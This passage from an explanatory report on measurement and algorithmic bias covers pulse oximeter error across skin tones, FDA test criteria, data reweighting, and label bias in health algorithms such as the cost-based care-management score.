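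A difference of a point or so matters because many patients are close to the cut-offs at which people act. Patients in the home scheme were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. With the worst of the five devices, patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower got a reading above 94% in 27% of cases if their skin was light and 62% if it was dark. Across the five devices, this rate of missed cases was between 5 and 35 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. The rate of false alarms was lower for patients with dark skin.

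Martin and colleagues argue that the effect of dark skin on an oximeter's accuracy depends on the patient's oxygen saturation. All five devices read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. Darker skin pushes the reading up, so it made the error worse in patients short of oxygen and could make it smaller in those with plenty. An auditor who averaged over all patients might find almost no difference in accuracy between skin tones, even though the devices were missing far more of the dark-skinned patients who needed help.

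EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, shows the same problem more clearly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the median reading was 1.7 points too low. Readings were too low in light, medium and dark skin, but less so in darker skin, by about half a point after statistical adjustment. If a hospital there lowered dark-skinned patients' readings by half a point, the groups' errors would be about equal, but the typical dark-skinned patient's reading would be further from the truth. To make the readings more accurate, the hospital would have to raise them for everyone, and most of all for patients with light skin.

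Only a fifth of the EquiOx readings were too high, but these were more likely to come from patients with dark skin, poor circulation or low oxygen. Readings that are too high can hide an emergency, so the median alone isn't enough to judge whether the devices were safe.

### Who gets a blood test

Reference measurements can come from an unrepresentative sample of patients. Drawing arterial blood is painful and carries some risk, so doctors do it mainly when a patient is very ill or something looks wrong. If they tend to order the test when a patient looks worse than the oximeter suggests, hospital records will overstate how often oximeters miss low oxygen. The comparison between Black and white patients might still be valid if doctors are equally suspicious of reassuring readings in both groups. If they aren't, some of the recorded gap could come from decisions about whom to test.

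The delay between the two measurements adds another error. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, they were typically four minutes apart and sometimes nine. A nurse who sees a low reading may turn up the oxygen before anyone draws blood, and the oximeter will then seem to have read too low. Patwari and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows of five and twenty minutes instead of ten, and the results did not differ significantly, which suggests that delay does not explain the racial gap in accuracy.

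Martin and colleagues and the EquiOx team avoided the delay by taking both measurements together, but they had to study very sick people. Martin and colleagues recruited patients on ventilators who already had a tube in an artery. Many such patients have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of pigment worse, so people checking themselves at home with the same devices might see smaller differences. The results also may not apply to the better oximeters that hospitals use, which the English study didn't evaluate.

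The problem seems to extend beyond intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) reports that readings on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals were more biased and less precise for Black patients. For these patients, an earlier reading's agreement with a blood test was also a weaker sign that later readings would be accurate. Testing a patient's blood once and correcting all later readings by the same amount may therefore work less well for Black patients.

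In laboratory tests, by contrast, researchers can lower volunteers' oxygen levels in steps and cover the whole range evenly, but the volunteers are healthy. An auditor would want both kinds of evidence and would trust a correction more if it worked in both settings.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it can do for an individual | What decides its size |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign or recalibrate the device | Reduce the error at its source | Blood tests |
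| Correct by measured pigment | Reduce the part of the error that pigment explains | Blood tests and a skin measurement |
| Subtract a race-based offset | Help some members of a group and harm others | The group's average error |
| Change the treatment threshold | Nothing, since the reading stays the same | Partly a view about which mistakes are worse |

If the spread of wavelengths in the oximeter's light causes the bias, a source with a narrower spread should reduce it without anyone needing to classify the patient. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that lasers removed the bias in a pilot study. Manufacturers are also selling new designs. Medtronic won US clearance for a processor that it says gives more consistent readings across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable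 SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a company figure of 1.6% for the sensor's overall error. That is good accuracy, but an overall figure can't show whether the error is the same on light and dark skin.

A less ambitious option is to recalibrate an existing design. A new calibration curve could raise the English devices' readings at high saturations and lower them at low ones, which would help patients of every skin colour. Recalibration alone would leave the gap in readings between light and dark skin, because the same light signal would still correspond to different saturations in different people.

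To correct for pigment, the device or the doctor would measure the patient's skin tone and adjust the reading by the amount that blood tests suggest for that tone. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* tests the idea in computer simulations of light passing through tissue. Hospitals would find it hard to adopt today because they don't routinely measure or record skin tone, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes. Skin tone also has no reference measurement of its own, and the result depends on which part of the body is measured.

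Even a perfect pigment correction would do less than its name suggests. The usual summary of oximeter error is the accuracy root mean square:

A_rms = √(average of (reading − arterial saturation)²)

In EquiOx it was 3.9 points, while pigment accounted for a difference of only 0.5 points. Removing that difference would be a real correction and could matter near a cut-off, but most individual readings would still be about as inaccurate as before.

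**Subtracting a race-based offset.** Suppose half of a group has readings 1 point too high and the other half has readings 3 points too high. The average error is 2 points, so a hospital subtracts 2 from every member's reading. The average error is now zero, but every reading is still wrong by 1 point. The readings that were 3 points too high are now more accurate, while those that were 1 point too high are now 1 point too low.

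If the original errors were 0 and 4, the same offset would add a 2-point error for the half of the group whose readings were accurate. A_rms for the group would still improve, from 2.8 to 2.0, because removing an average error always lowers it. An offset based on blood tests can therefore restore accuracy for the group as a whole and still make some members' readings worse, and an auditor should report both. A correction by pigment could remove all the error in either example, but only if pigment separates the two halves.

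Patwari and colleagues showed that an offset can't make oximeters equally good at detecting low oxygen in Black and white patients. They treated any reading below a cut-off as a warning and checked how well these warnings identified true saturations below 88%.

| Patients and cut-off | Low-oxygen cases detected | False alarms among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| White, 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black, 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
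| Black, 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Using a cut-off of 90.5% for Black patients has the same effect as subtracting 2 points from their readings and keeping the old cut-off. It nearly equalises detection, but false alarms become more common for Black patients than for white patients. No other offset equalises both rates, because Black patients' errors are more scattered. For Asian patients, whose errors were distributed more like white patients', an offset of 1 point came close to equalising both rates, though there was far less data.

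A doctor can instead leave the reading alone and raise the target oxygen level. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes an early finding that a target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%. A higher target protects more people from low oxygen but also gives some people more oxygen than they need.

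Suppose 50 of 1,000 Black patients have dangerously low oxygen. Based on figures from Patwari and colleagues, moving the cut-off from 88.5% to 90.5% would detect about four more of the 50 and cause about eleven more false alarms among the other 950. Blood tests can supply those numbers, but they can't determine whether four more detected cases are worth eleven more false alarms. Someone who makes the change is judging that missing a case of low oxygen is at least three times as bad as responding unnecessarily. That judgment seems easy to accept if the response is a blood test, but less so if it is a long course of extra oxygen.

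### The FDA's draft test

The international standard for oximeters requires data from only ten people, has no requirement for skin tone and uses A_rms as its only measure of accuracy. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended more diverse testing but did not require it. Sleep Review describes a study that searched FDA clearance summaries for 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour and found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them.

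The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposes a much larger test, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements, and true saturations spread evenly between 70% and 100%. Researchers would classify volunteers' foreheads by eye on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). They would also measure the typology angle on the forehead and where the sensor touches the skin. At least half of the volunteers in the darkest band should have a forehead angle of −50 degrees or lower, which stops a manufacturer from filling the band with people of medium skin tone.

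A device would pass if it met three criteria with statistical confidence:

- A_rms is below 3 points across all volunteers.
- The largest difference in average error between any two Monk bands is below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above that.
- The difference in average error across 100 degrees of typology angle stays within the same two limits.

Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may be too loose because it is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and those differences produced very unequal rates of missed cases. They suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria because doctors and patients act on fixed cut-offs. Measurement can show whether a device meets the limit, but choosing the limit is a value judgment about how much inequality a regulator will tolerate in exchange for cheaper or more widely available devices.

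The second and third criteria also measure whether errors are equal across skin tones, not whether readings are accurate. A device that has no average error on light skin but reads 2 points too high on dark skin fails them. If its maker changed it to read 2 points too high on everyone, the difference would vanish. With random scatter of 1.5 points, A_rms would be √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so the device would pass all three tests despite being less accurate for light-skinned patients and no better for anyone else. There is no sign that a manufacturer has tried this, but an auditor should check the error in each band as well as the difference between bands.

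Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and others, who called the FDA's draft guidelines a great step forward but warned that they could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria.

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that, for the fiscal year that began in October, the agency put the final version on its second-tier list of documents, which it will publish if resources permit. Even a final version would only recommend these tests, and manufacturers could propose other ways to show that their devices work.

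### When other tools use the reading

Oximeter readings also feed into risk scores and treatment decisions. In the records from 178 hospitals, reassuring readings hid low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model that predicts deterioration from the reading alone would assign the same risk to Black and white patients with the same reading, and would probably underestimate it for Black patients. A race term might recover part of the missing information but, like the offset, it would treat everyone in the group alike.

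Clinics often score the severity of sleep apnoea by counting pauses in breathing that lower the oximeter reading by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which this method picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. This could make Black patients' apnoea look milder than it is. But airflow is not a measure of blood oxygen, so some of the difference could reflect real variation in how far people's oxygen fell.

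The effect on treatment is less clear. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, asked whether oximeter discrepancies change who goes on a ventilator and for how long. In two large sets of intensive care records, they compared the expected ventilation rate and duration for Black patients with an estimate of what these would have been if their oxygen measurements alone had followed the pattern of similar white patients. The difference in measurements had little effect on how many patients were ventilated. It had more effect on how long ventilation lasted, but by an amount that varied between the two sets of records.

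The oxygen measurements in that comparison include the true arterial saturation, the oximeter reading, and the gap between them. The estimate may therefore mix device error with real differences in patients' oxygen levels, and correcting the oximeter would remove only the device error.

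## Reweighting data: matching a population or equalising groups

Correcting an oximeter changes the number on its display. Developers of predictive models often intervene earlier, by giving some training records more weight than others. Some do this to make the data resemble the population the model will be used on, and others to make social groups look alike in the data. People call both practices "reweighting", but they use different formulas and need different evidence to justify them.

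### Weights that match a population

Suppose a model is meant to predict who will be admitted to hospital within a year. Half of the population belongs to group A, where the true admission rate is 10%, and half to group B, where it is 30%, so the overall rate is 20%. The developer has 1,000 accurate records, but 800 of them come from A. The records include 80 admissions from A and 60 from B, which gives an overall rate of 14%.

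To correct this sampling error, the developer gives each record a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

The raw average multiplies each group's rate by its share of the sample. Weighting replaces that share with the group's share of the population. Each weight is the population share divided by the sample share, which is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B. The 80 admissions from A now count as 50 and the 60 from B count as 150, making 200 in 1,000, or the true 20%. The rates within the groups are still 10% and 30%.

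Statisticians call this importance weighting, or post-stratification when they apply it to the cells of a survey. In a typical example, *Association between Antidepressant Treatment during Pregnancy and Postpartum Self-Harm Ideation* sorts women into cells by age and education, then weights the women in each cell by that cell's share of all women giving birth divided by its share of the sample.

One of the method's three assumptions is that the developer knows each group's share of the population. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) likewise says that weights can correct under-representation if someone can quantify it.

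Another is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the population had some chance of entering the sample. No weight can make up for a group with no records. If a group has only a few, each gets a large weight and the estimate becomes unstable. A standard formula for the cost is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 640, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 640 drawn at random.

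The last assumption is that outcomes depend on the weighted variables in the same way in the sample and the population. Suppose people in B who were admitted to hospital were half as likely as others in B to enter the data. The recorded rate in B would then be about 18% instead of 30%, and the weighted estimate would be about 14%, even though the weights match the population's shares exactly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that nobody can test this kind of assumption from the data alone, because the test would require the missing records.

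Machine-learning researchers distinguish two versions of the problem. In the first, covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between the sample and the population, but people with the same inputs have the same risk in both. Developers correct for this by weighting each record by how common its inputs are in the population relative to the sample, as in the example.

In label shift, the outcome is more or less common in the population of use than in the data, but the people who have it look the same in both. A disease might produce the same symptoms everywhere but be rarer in one town. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the weights as π/π₀ for cases and (1 − π)/(1 − π₀) for everyone else, where π is the prevalence in the population of use and π₀ is the prevalence in the data. They note that developers often train medical models on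 more balanced data than clinics see. If half the training patients were ill but only 10% of the clinic's patients are, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and a patient whose risk the original model put at 50% has a corrected risk of 10%.

### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank is a health database used in thousands of studies. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for people of the same ages in the same areas. Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average. The raw data even suggested that people born before 1950 were less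 likely to be in poor health than younger people.

The team estimated each person's chance of volunteering from ten characteristics, including education, employment and self-reported health, and weighted people by the inverse of that chance. Weighting raised the share in poor health to 8.5%. It also removed, on average, 87% of the error across a set of relationships between pairs of variables.

That figure slightly overstates how well the weights work, because van Alten and colleagues used the same variables to build and test them. For a harder test, they took each pair of variables out of the weighting model before checking the relationship between them. The weights still removed about 69% of the error. This second figure is a better guide for researchers who want to use the weights to study things the census doesn't record.

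The gain in accuracy came with a large loss of precision. The effective sample size fell to 32% of the original, or about 157,000 people out of 491,000. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* shows how uneven such weights can be. Its weights, built from a national health survey, ranged from 0.02 to 50, so one volunteer could count 2,500 times as much as another.

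Van Alten and colleagues also chose a specific target population, the people UK Biobank could have invited. Their weights don't make the volunteers representative of Britain as a whole, because most of the centres were in cities.

### Weights that make groups equal

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a different set of weights, which they called "reweighing":

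weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Each combination of group and outcome, such as "group B and admitted", is weighted by how often it would occur if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how often it occurs in the data. After weighting, every group has the same outcome rate. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains that the aim is demographic parity, which means that a model gives positive predictions to the same share of each group.

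Here is what reweighing does to the hospital records after the population weights have brought the overall rate to 20%.

| Records | Share of the data | Share if group and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, admitted | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |
| A, not admitted | 45% | 40% | 0.89 |
| B, admitted | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |
| B, not admitted | 35% | 40% | 1.14 |

Both groups now have a rate of 20%. The overall rate is still correct, but A's rate is 10 points too high and B's is 10 points too low. But if the recorded difference was an error and the true rate is 20% in both groups, the same weights make both rates correct.

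A developer who skips the population weights and reweighs the raw sample gets 14% for both groups. That rate is wrong by 4 points for A and 16 for B, because A makes up most of the sample and so has the most influence on the overall rate.

Reweighing amounts to a label-shift correction that assumes every group's true rate equals the overall rate. B's weights of 0.67 and 1.14, for example, are what the label-shift formula gives for a group whose rate is 30% in the data and 20% in the population. If the assumption is true, and the data simply contain too many or too few cases from each group, reweighing restores accuracy. But every number in the reweighing formula comes from the training data, so the formula provides no evidence for the assumption.

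Kamiran and Calders describe three situations in which someone might want their methods, and each leads to a different verdict. In one, researchers survey patients in different hospitals, and some hospitals are quicker than others to record anxiety. Correcting for the differences between hospitals restores accuracy if they are differences in labelling. In another, an employment bureau has records of which applicants companies hired, and the companies favoured white men for senior posts. Kamiran and Calders want to predict only the part of the companies' interest that has nothing to do with race or gender, which changes the target of prediction.

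In the remaining situation, a bank can't observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. If family support varies by ethnicity, using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate. Kamiran and Calders accept this but still reject the practice on ethical and legal grounds. Removing the difference then imposes a value. They point to a similar choice in European law, where a 2011 court ruling stopped insurers from charging women less than men despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

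They also calculated the least accuracy that a perfect classifier must give up to reach equal rates. If it has to keep the overall rate unchanged, the loss is

loss of accuracy = 2 × (A's share) × (B's share) × (reduction in the gap)

In the hospital example, the loss in accuracy is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points. The classifier must wrongly flag 10 in every 100 members of A and miss 10 in every 100 members of B. The formula measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, so the loss is real only if the records are right.

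### Who bears the cost

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated data with accurate records. In one set of simulations, a minority made up 20% of the data and had an event rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without reweighing and 36.8% with it, which is about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority.

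The gap between the groups' rates of missed cases shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, and only a quarter from missing fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The minority's missed cases also rose in all five other kinds of model the team tried.

For a logistic regression that includes group membership, Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighing shifts the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount:

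shift = logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

In the hospital example, the shift for B is −0.54, so a member of B whose true risk is 50% would get a prediction of 37%. If the developer had reweighed the raw sample, the shift would have been −0.97 and the prediction 28%. A small group usually gets the larger shift because its rate is further from the overall rate.

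Real records may be inaccurate, whereas simulated ones can be accurate by design. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show how errors in the records could change whether reweighing makes predictions more or less accurate. If a minority has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers that group's predicted risk and hides some of its cases. If doctors screen and treat the minority less often, its recorded rate may be too low. Reweighing would then raise its predicted risk and might correct part of the error.

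It is hard to know whether reweighting matches a population or equalises groups. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) developed a model of postpartum depression for use in a hospital system, described in *Preparing for the bedside*. The 2019 records showed depression in 9.8% of patients, but the team suspected that this was the rate of treatment, not of illness. They calculated one set of weights from the hospital's own rates and another from a published prevalence of one in seven. The published figure may make the overall rate more accurate, but a single figure for everyone can't show whether the true rate differs by race. In the end, they removed race from the model instead.

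In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) defined the outcome by patients' scores on screening questionnaires. Their models flagged patients from racial and ethnic minorities more often than white patients and missed fewer of their cases, the reverse of the pattern in earlier work. An auditor would need to know which definition of the outcome is closer to the illness before judging any weights. The same problem arises when developers correct individual labels.

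### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

Developers can also keep the data weights unchanged and require the model to treat groups equally in some respect. One such requirement is equal opportunity, which means that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* describes when this requirement makes a model more accurate.

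Blum and Stangl assume that the data for group A are accurate, while the data for group B are missing some people at random or wrongly mark some qualified people as unqualified. They also assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in both. Together, these assumptions imply that the two groups are equally likely to be qualified.

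Suppose the best classifier would accept 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 80% of those accepted from each group are qualified. The records wrongly list 48 of the 80 qualified people from B as unqualified, so only 32 of the 100 are recorded as qualified. A model that minimises errors against these records will reject all 100.

Under equal opportunity, the model can't reject everyone in B unless it also rejects everyone in A. Rejecting everyone in both groups would remove 36 recorded errors in B but add 180 in A, so the model accepts both sets of people, as the best classifier would. That classifier still satisfies the constraint on the faulty records. Because the mislabelling was random, it accepts the same share as before of the people in B who are still recorded as qualified.

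Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier, given enough data, when two conditions hold:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₁(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ*₀] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₀ − *ηβ*₁(1 − 2*ν*)] > 0

Here *r* is B's share of the population and *η* is the best classifier's error rate. *β*₁ is the chance that a qualified member of B stays in the data, *β*₀ is the same chance for an unqualified member, and *ν* is the chance that a qualified member is recorded as unqualified. If the first condition fails, the model rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it accepts everyone. In the example, *r* is 0.25, *η* is 0.2, *ν* is 0.6 and nobody is missing from the data, so both conditions hold. If B made up three-quarters of the population instead, the first would fail. When B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier's error rate is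 below a quarter, both conditions hold however bad B's data are, provided some correctly labelled records remain.

Reweighting is less robust. Blum and Stangl show that raising the weight of B's qualified people until the groups' rates match can fix either missing people or wrong labels, but not always both. Suppose 60 of 240 people in B are qualified. The data omit 120 of the 180 unqualified people and mislabel 30 of the qualified people as unqualified. The records now show 30 qualified people out of 120, which is the correct rate of 25%. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

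Later work both extends and limits the result. Sharma proves that in Blum and Stangl's setting the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The result also holds if the classifier's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it is below a fixed limit and the groups' base rates are equal. For any data distribution, a version holds if the classifier can abstain on uncertain cases and already satisfies equal opportunity on the rest. But if the same bias acts on the data repeatedly, and each round removes some of B's unqualified people, recovery eventually becomes impossible.

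The choice of fairness constraint matters too. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied what happens when past decision-makers mislabelled qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. Models trained on the faulty data to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity still satisfied that constraint on correct data, but models trained to equalise false positive rates did not. Without a constraint, the labelling errors affect only decisions about the disadvantaged group. A constraint ties the two groups' decisions together, so the same errors can also change who gets accepted from the other group.

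An auditor can't determine from any of these results whether two groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, and they concede that this may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption with cases such as offences that groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at sharply different rates. If the hospital admission rates of 10% and 30% are real, their theorem doesn't apply and gives no reason to expect a constraint to improve accuracy.

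### Checking the weights

An auditor should first find out where the weights came from. Population weights need a figure from outside the training data, such as a census total, and the developer should be able to produce it. In AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, the function for Kamiran and Calders' method requires the user to name the privileged and unprivileged groups but not to supply population figures. Its documentation gives the purpose as "to ensure fairness before classification". Weights from this function impose equality unless the developer has separate evidence that the recorded difference between the groups is wrong. Other weights follow from a decision about representation, such as the equal shares for four racial groups in GLI-Global.

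Some weights don't appear in the documentation. Deleting a record, for example, gives it a weight of zero. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found in 2019 that common fairness toolkits, including AIF360, either deleted incomplete records or left users to deal with them beforehand. In one widely used US census dataset, about 6% of people had no recorded occupation, and statistical tests showed that the gaps were not random. An auditor should ask how many records the developer dropped and from which groups.

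The next step is to compare the weighted sample with outside totals. Agreement on the variables that set the weights shows only that the developer did the arithmetic correctly. A better test uses variables not used in the weighting, as van Alten and colleagues did. The auditor should also ask for the largest weights and the effective sample size, since a few heavily weighted people can determine the result for a whole group.

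The most direct test of whether reweighting restores accuracy is whether it reduces error in a fresh, unweighted sample from the population the model will be used on. Among 500 people from A and 500 from B, the hospital model with population weights should predict about 50 admissions in A and 150 in B, and about that many should occur. The reweighed model would predict 100 in each group. Both models get the total of 200 right, so the auditor has to compare predictions with outcomes within each group.

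Applying the reweighing weights to the test sample would hide the error, because the weighted outcomes would also come to 100 in each group. Kamiran and Calders avoided this by testing their models on unmodified data. But a fresh sample can show whether reweighing made the model more accurate only if its outcomes are more reliable than the training records. If the same doctors who under-diagnose one group also record the new outcomes, those outcomes will contain the same error.

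## Correcting or replacing the recorded outcome: illness and arrests

A clinic's records list 12% of its patients as having diabetes, but its doctors have not tested everyone. A developer who trains a model on these records can estimate how many cases the doctors missed and adjust the predictions to match. The target is still diabetes, and blood tests can show whether the adjustment made the predictions more accurate. The developer could instead predict hospital bills. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the clinic wants the model to do, which blood tests cannot settle. Researchers use the term "label bias" in both situations, so the two are easy to confuse.

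### From the recorded rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe how often records get a condition wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the records list as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the records list as free of it. In these terms, with *p* as the true rate, Favier and colleagues' model of label errors becomes

recorded rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

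The records list some people who are ill and, if specificity is below 100%, some who are not. Solving for *p* gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the records show diabetes in 12% of both group A and group B, and never list a healthy person as ill. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in A but only 60% in B. The true rates are then 0.12 / 0.80 = 15% in A and 0.12 / 0.60 = 20% in B. A model could match the records perfectly and still miss this difference. Correcting for the undiagnosed cases makes the groups' rates unequal, whereas equalising the recorded rates would change nothing because they are already equal.

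Small errors in specificity also change the results. If the records wrongly list 2% of healthy people in each group as ill, the estimated true rates fall to about 13% and 17%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, ill and healthy people are equally likely to be listed, so the list contains no information about who is ill and the formula divides by zero.

The formula corrects a group's rate but doesn't identify the people whose diagnoses were missed. In group B, 8 of every 88 unlisted people have diabetes, and a developer who wants to relabel them needs another way to find them. If doctors miss cases at random within the group, dividing each member's predicted risk by 0.60 corrects it. If they mostly miss people who rarely visit, the same division overstates the risk for frequent visitors and still understates it for everyone else.

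### Checking a subsample

Finding the error rates requires measuring a random subsample properly. Companies now do this routinely to check language models' labels. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, and the company compares the model's labels with human judgments.

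When violations are rare, false alarms do most of the damage. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everything else. It will report a rate of about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. The misclassification formula recovers the true figure:

(0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.90 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Dobi and colleagues choose the posts for checking by the same random method as the main sample. A model may make more mistakes on popular or risky posts, so error rates from a convenient set of test cases could be wrong for the main sample. By default the company reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers gets close to the smallest change the company needs to detect. Most posts the model wrongly flags are borderline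 rather than harmless, but they still count as errors because the target is the policy as written.

Checking only the cases a model identifies can miss the main error. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. Nearly every job it labelled as remote was remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught, because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advert, and long adverts are usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap was about 9% using the model's labels and about 15% after correction.

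The misclassification formula could have corrected the number of remote jobs but not the pay gap, because the model's errors were related to pay. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. Labelling more adverts would not have helped, since the model would have kept missing the same sort of job. This is one data set, but the same problem could happen in a clinic whose doctors miss the mildest cases in one group and the most serious in another.

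Checkers therefore need to look at both listed and unlisted people in every group, and they should not know the outcome under study. One person's judgements of job adverts followed pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though Farahat calls this evidence suggestive. The benchmark can also be wrong. In 86% of the cases where the model seemed to have mislabelled an office job as remote, the advert itself described remote work and the employer had filled in the form incorrectly.

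The subsample also has to be large enough. If testers examine 500 people in group B and find 100 with diabetes, of whom the records list 60, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The corrected rate is then between 17% and 24%.

### When cost stood in for illness

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. For their 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, inputs and label of one widely used algorithm, along with the patients' later medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely see.

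The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The score was a much worse guide to illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

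Black patients cost $1,801 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' attitudes. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

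To measure the effect on selection, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

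To test the label more fairly, the team trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome. None of them used race. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
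| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The share of Black patients varied much more, and nearly doubled from the cost label to the illness label.

Doctors did little to make up for the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

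The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### The 2026 re-audit

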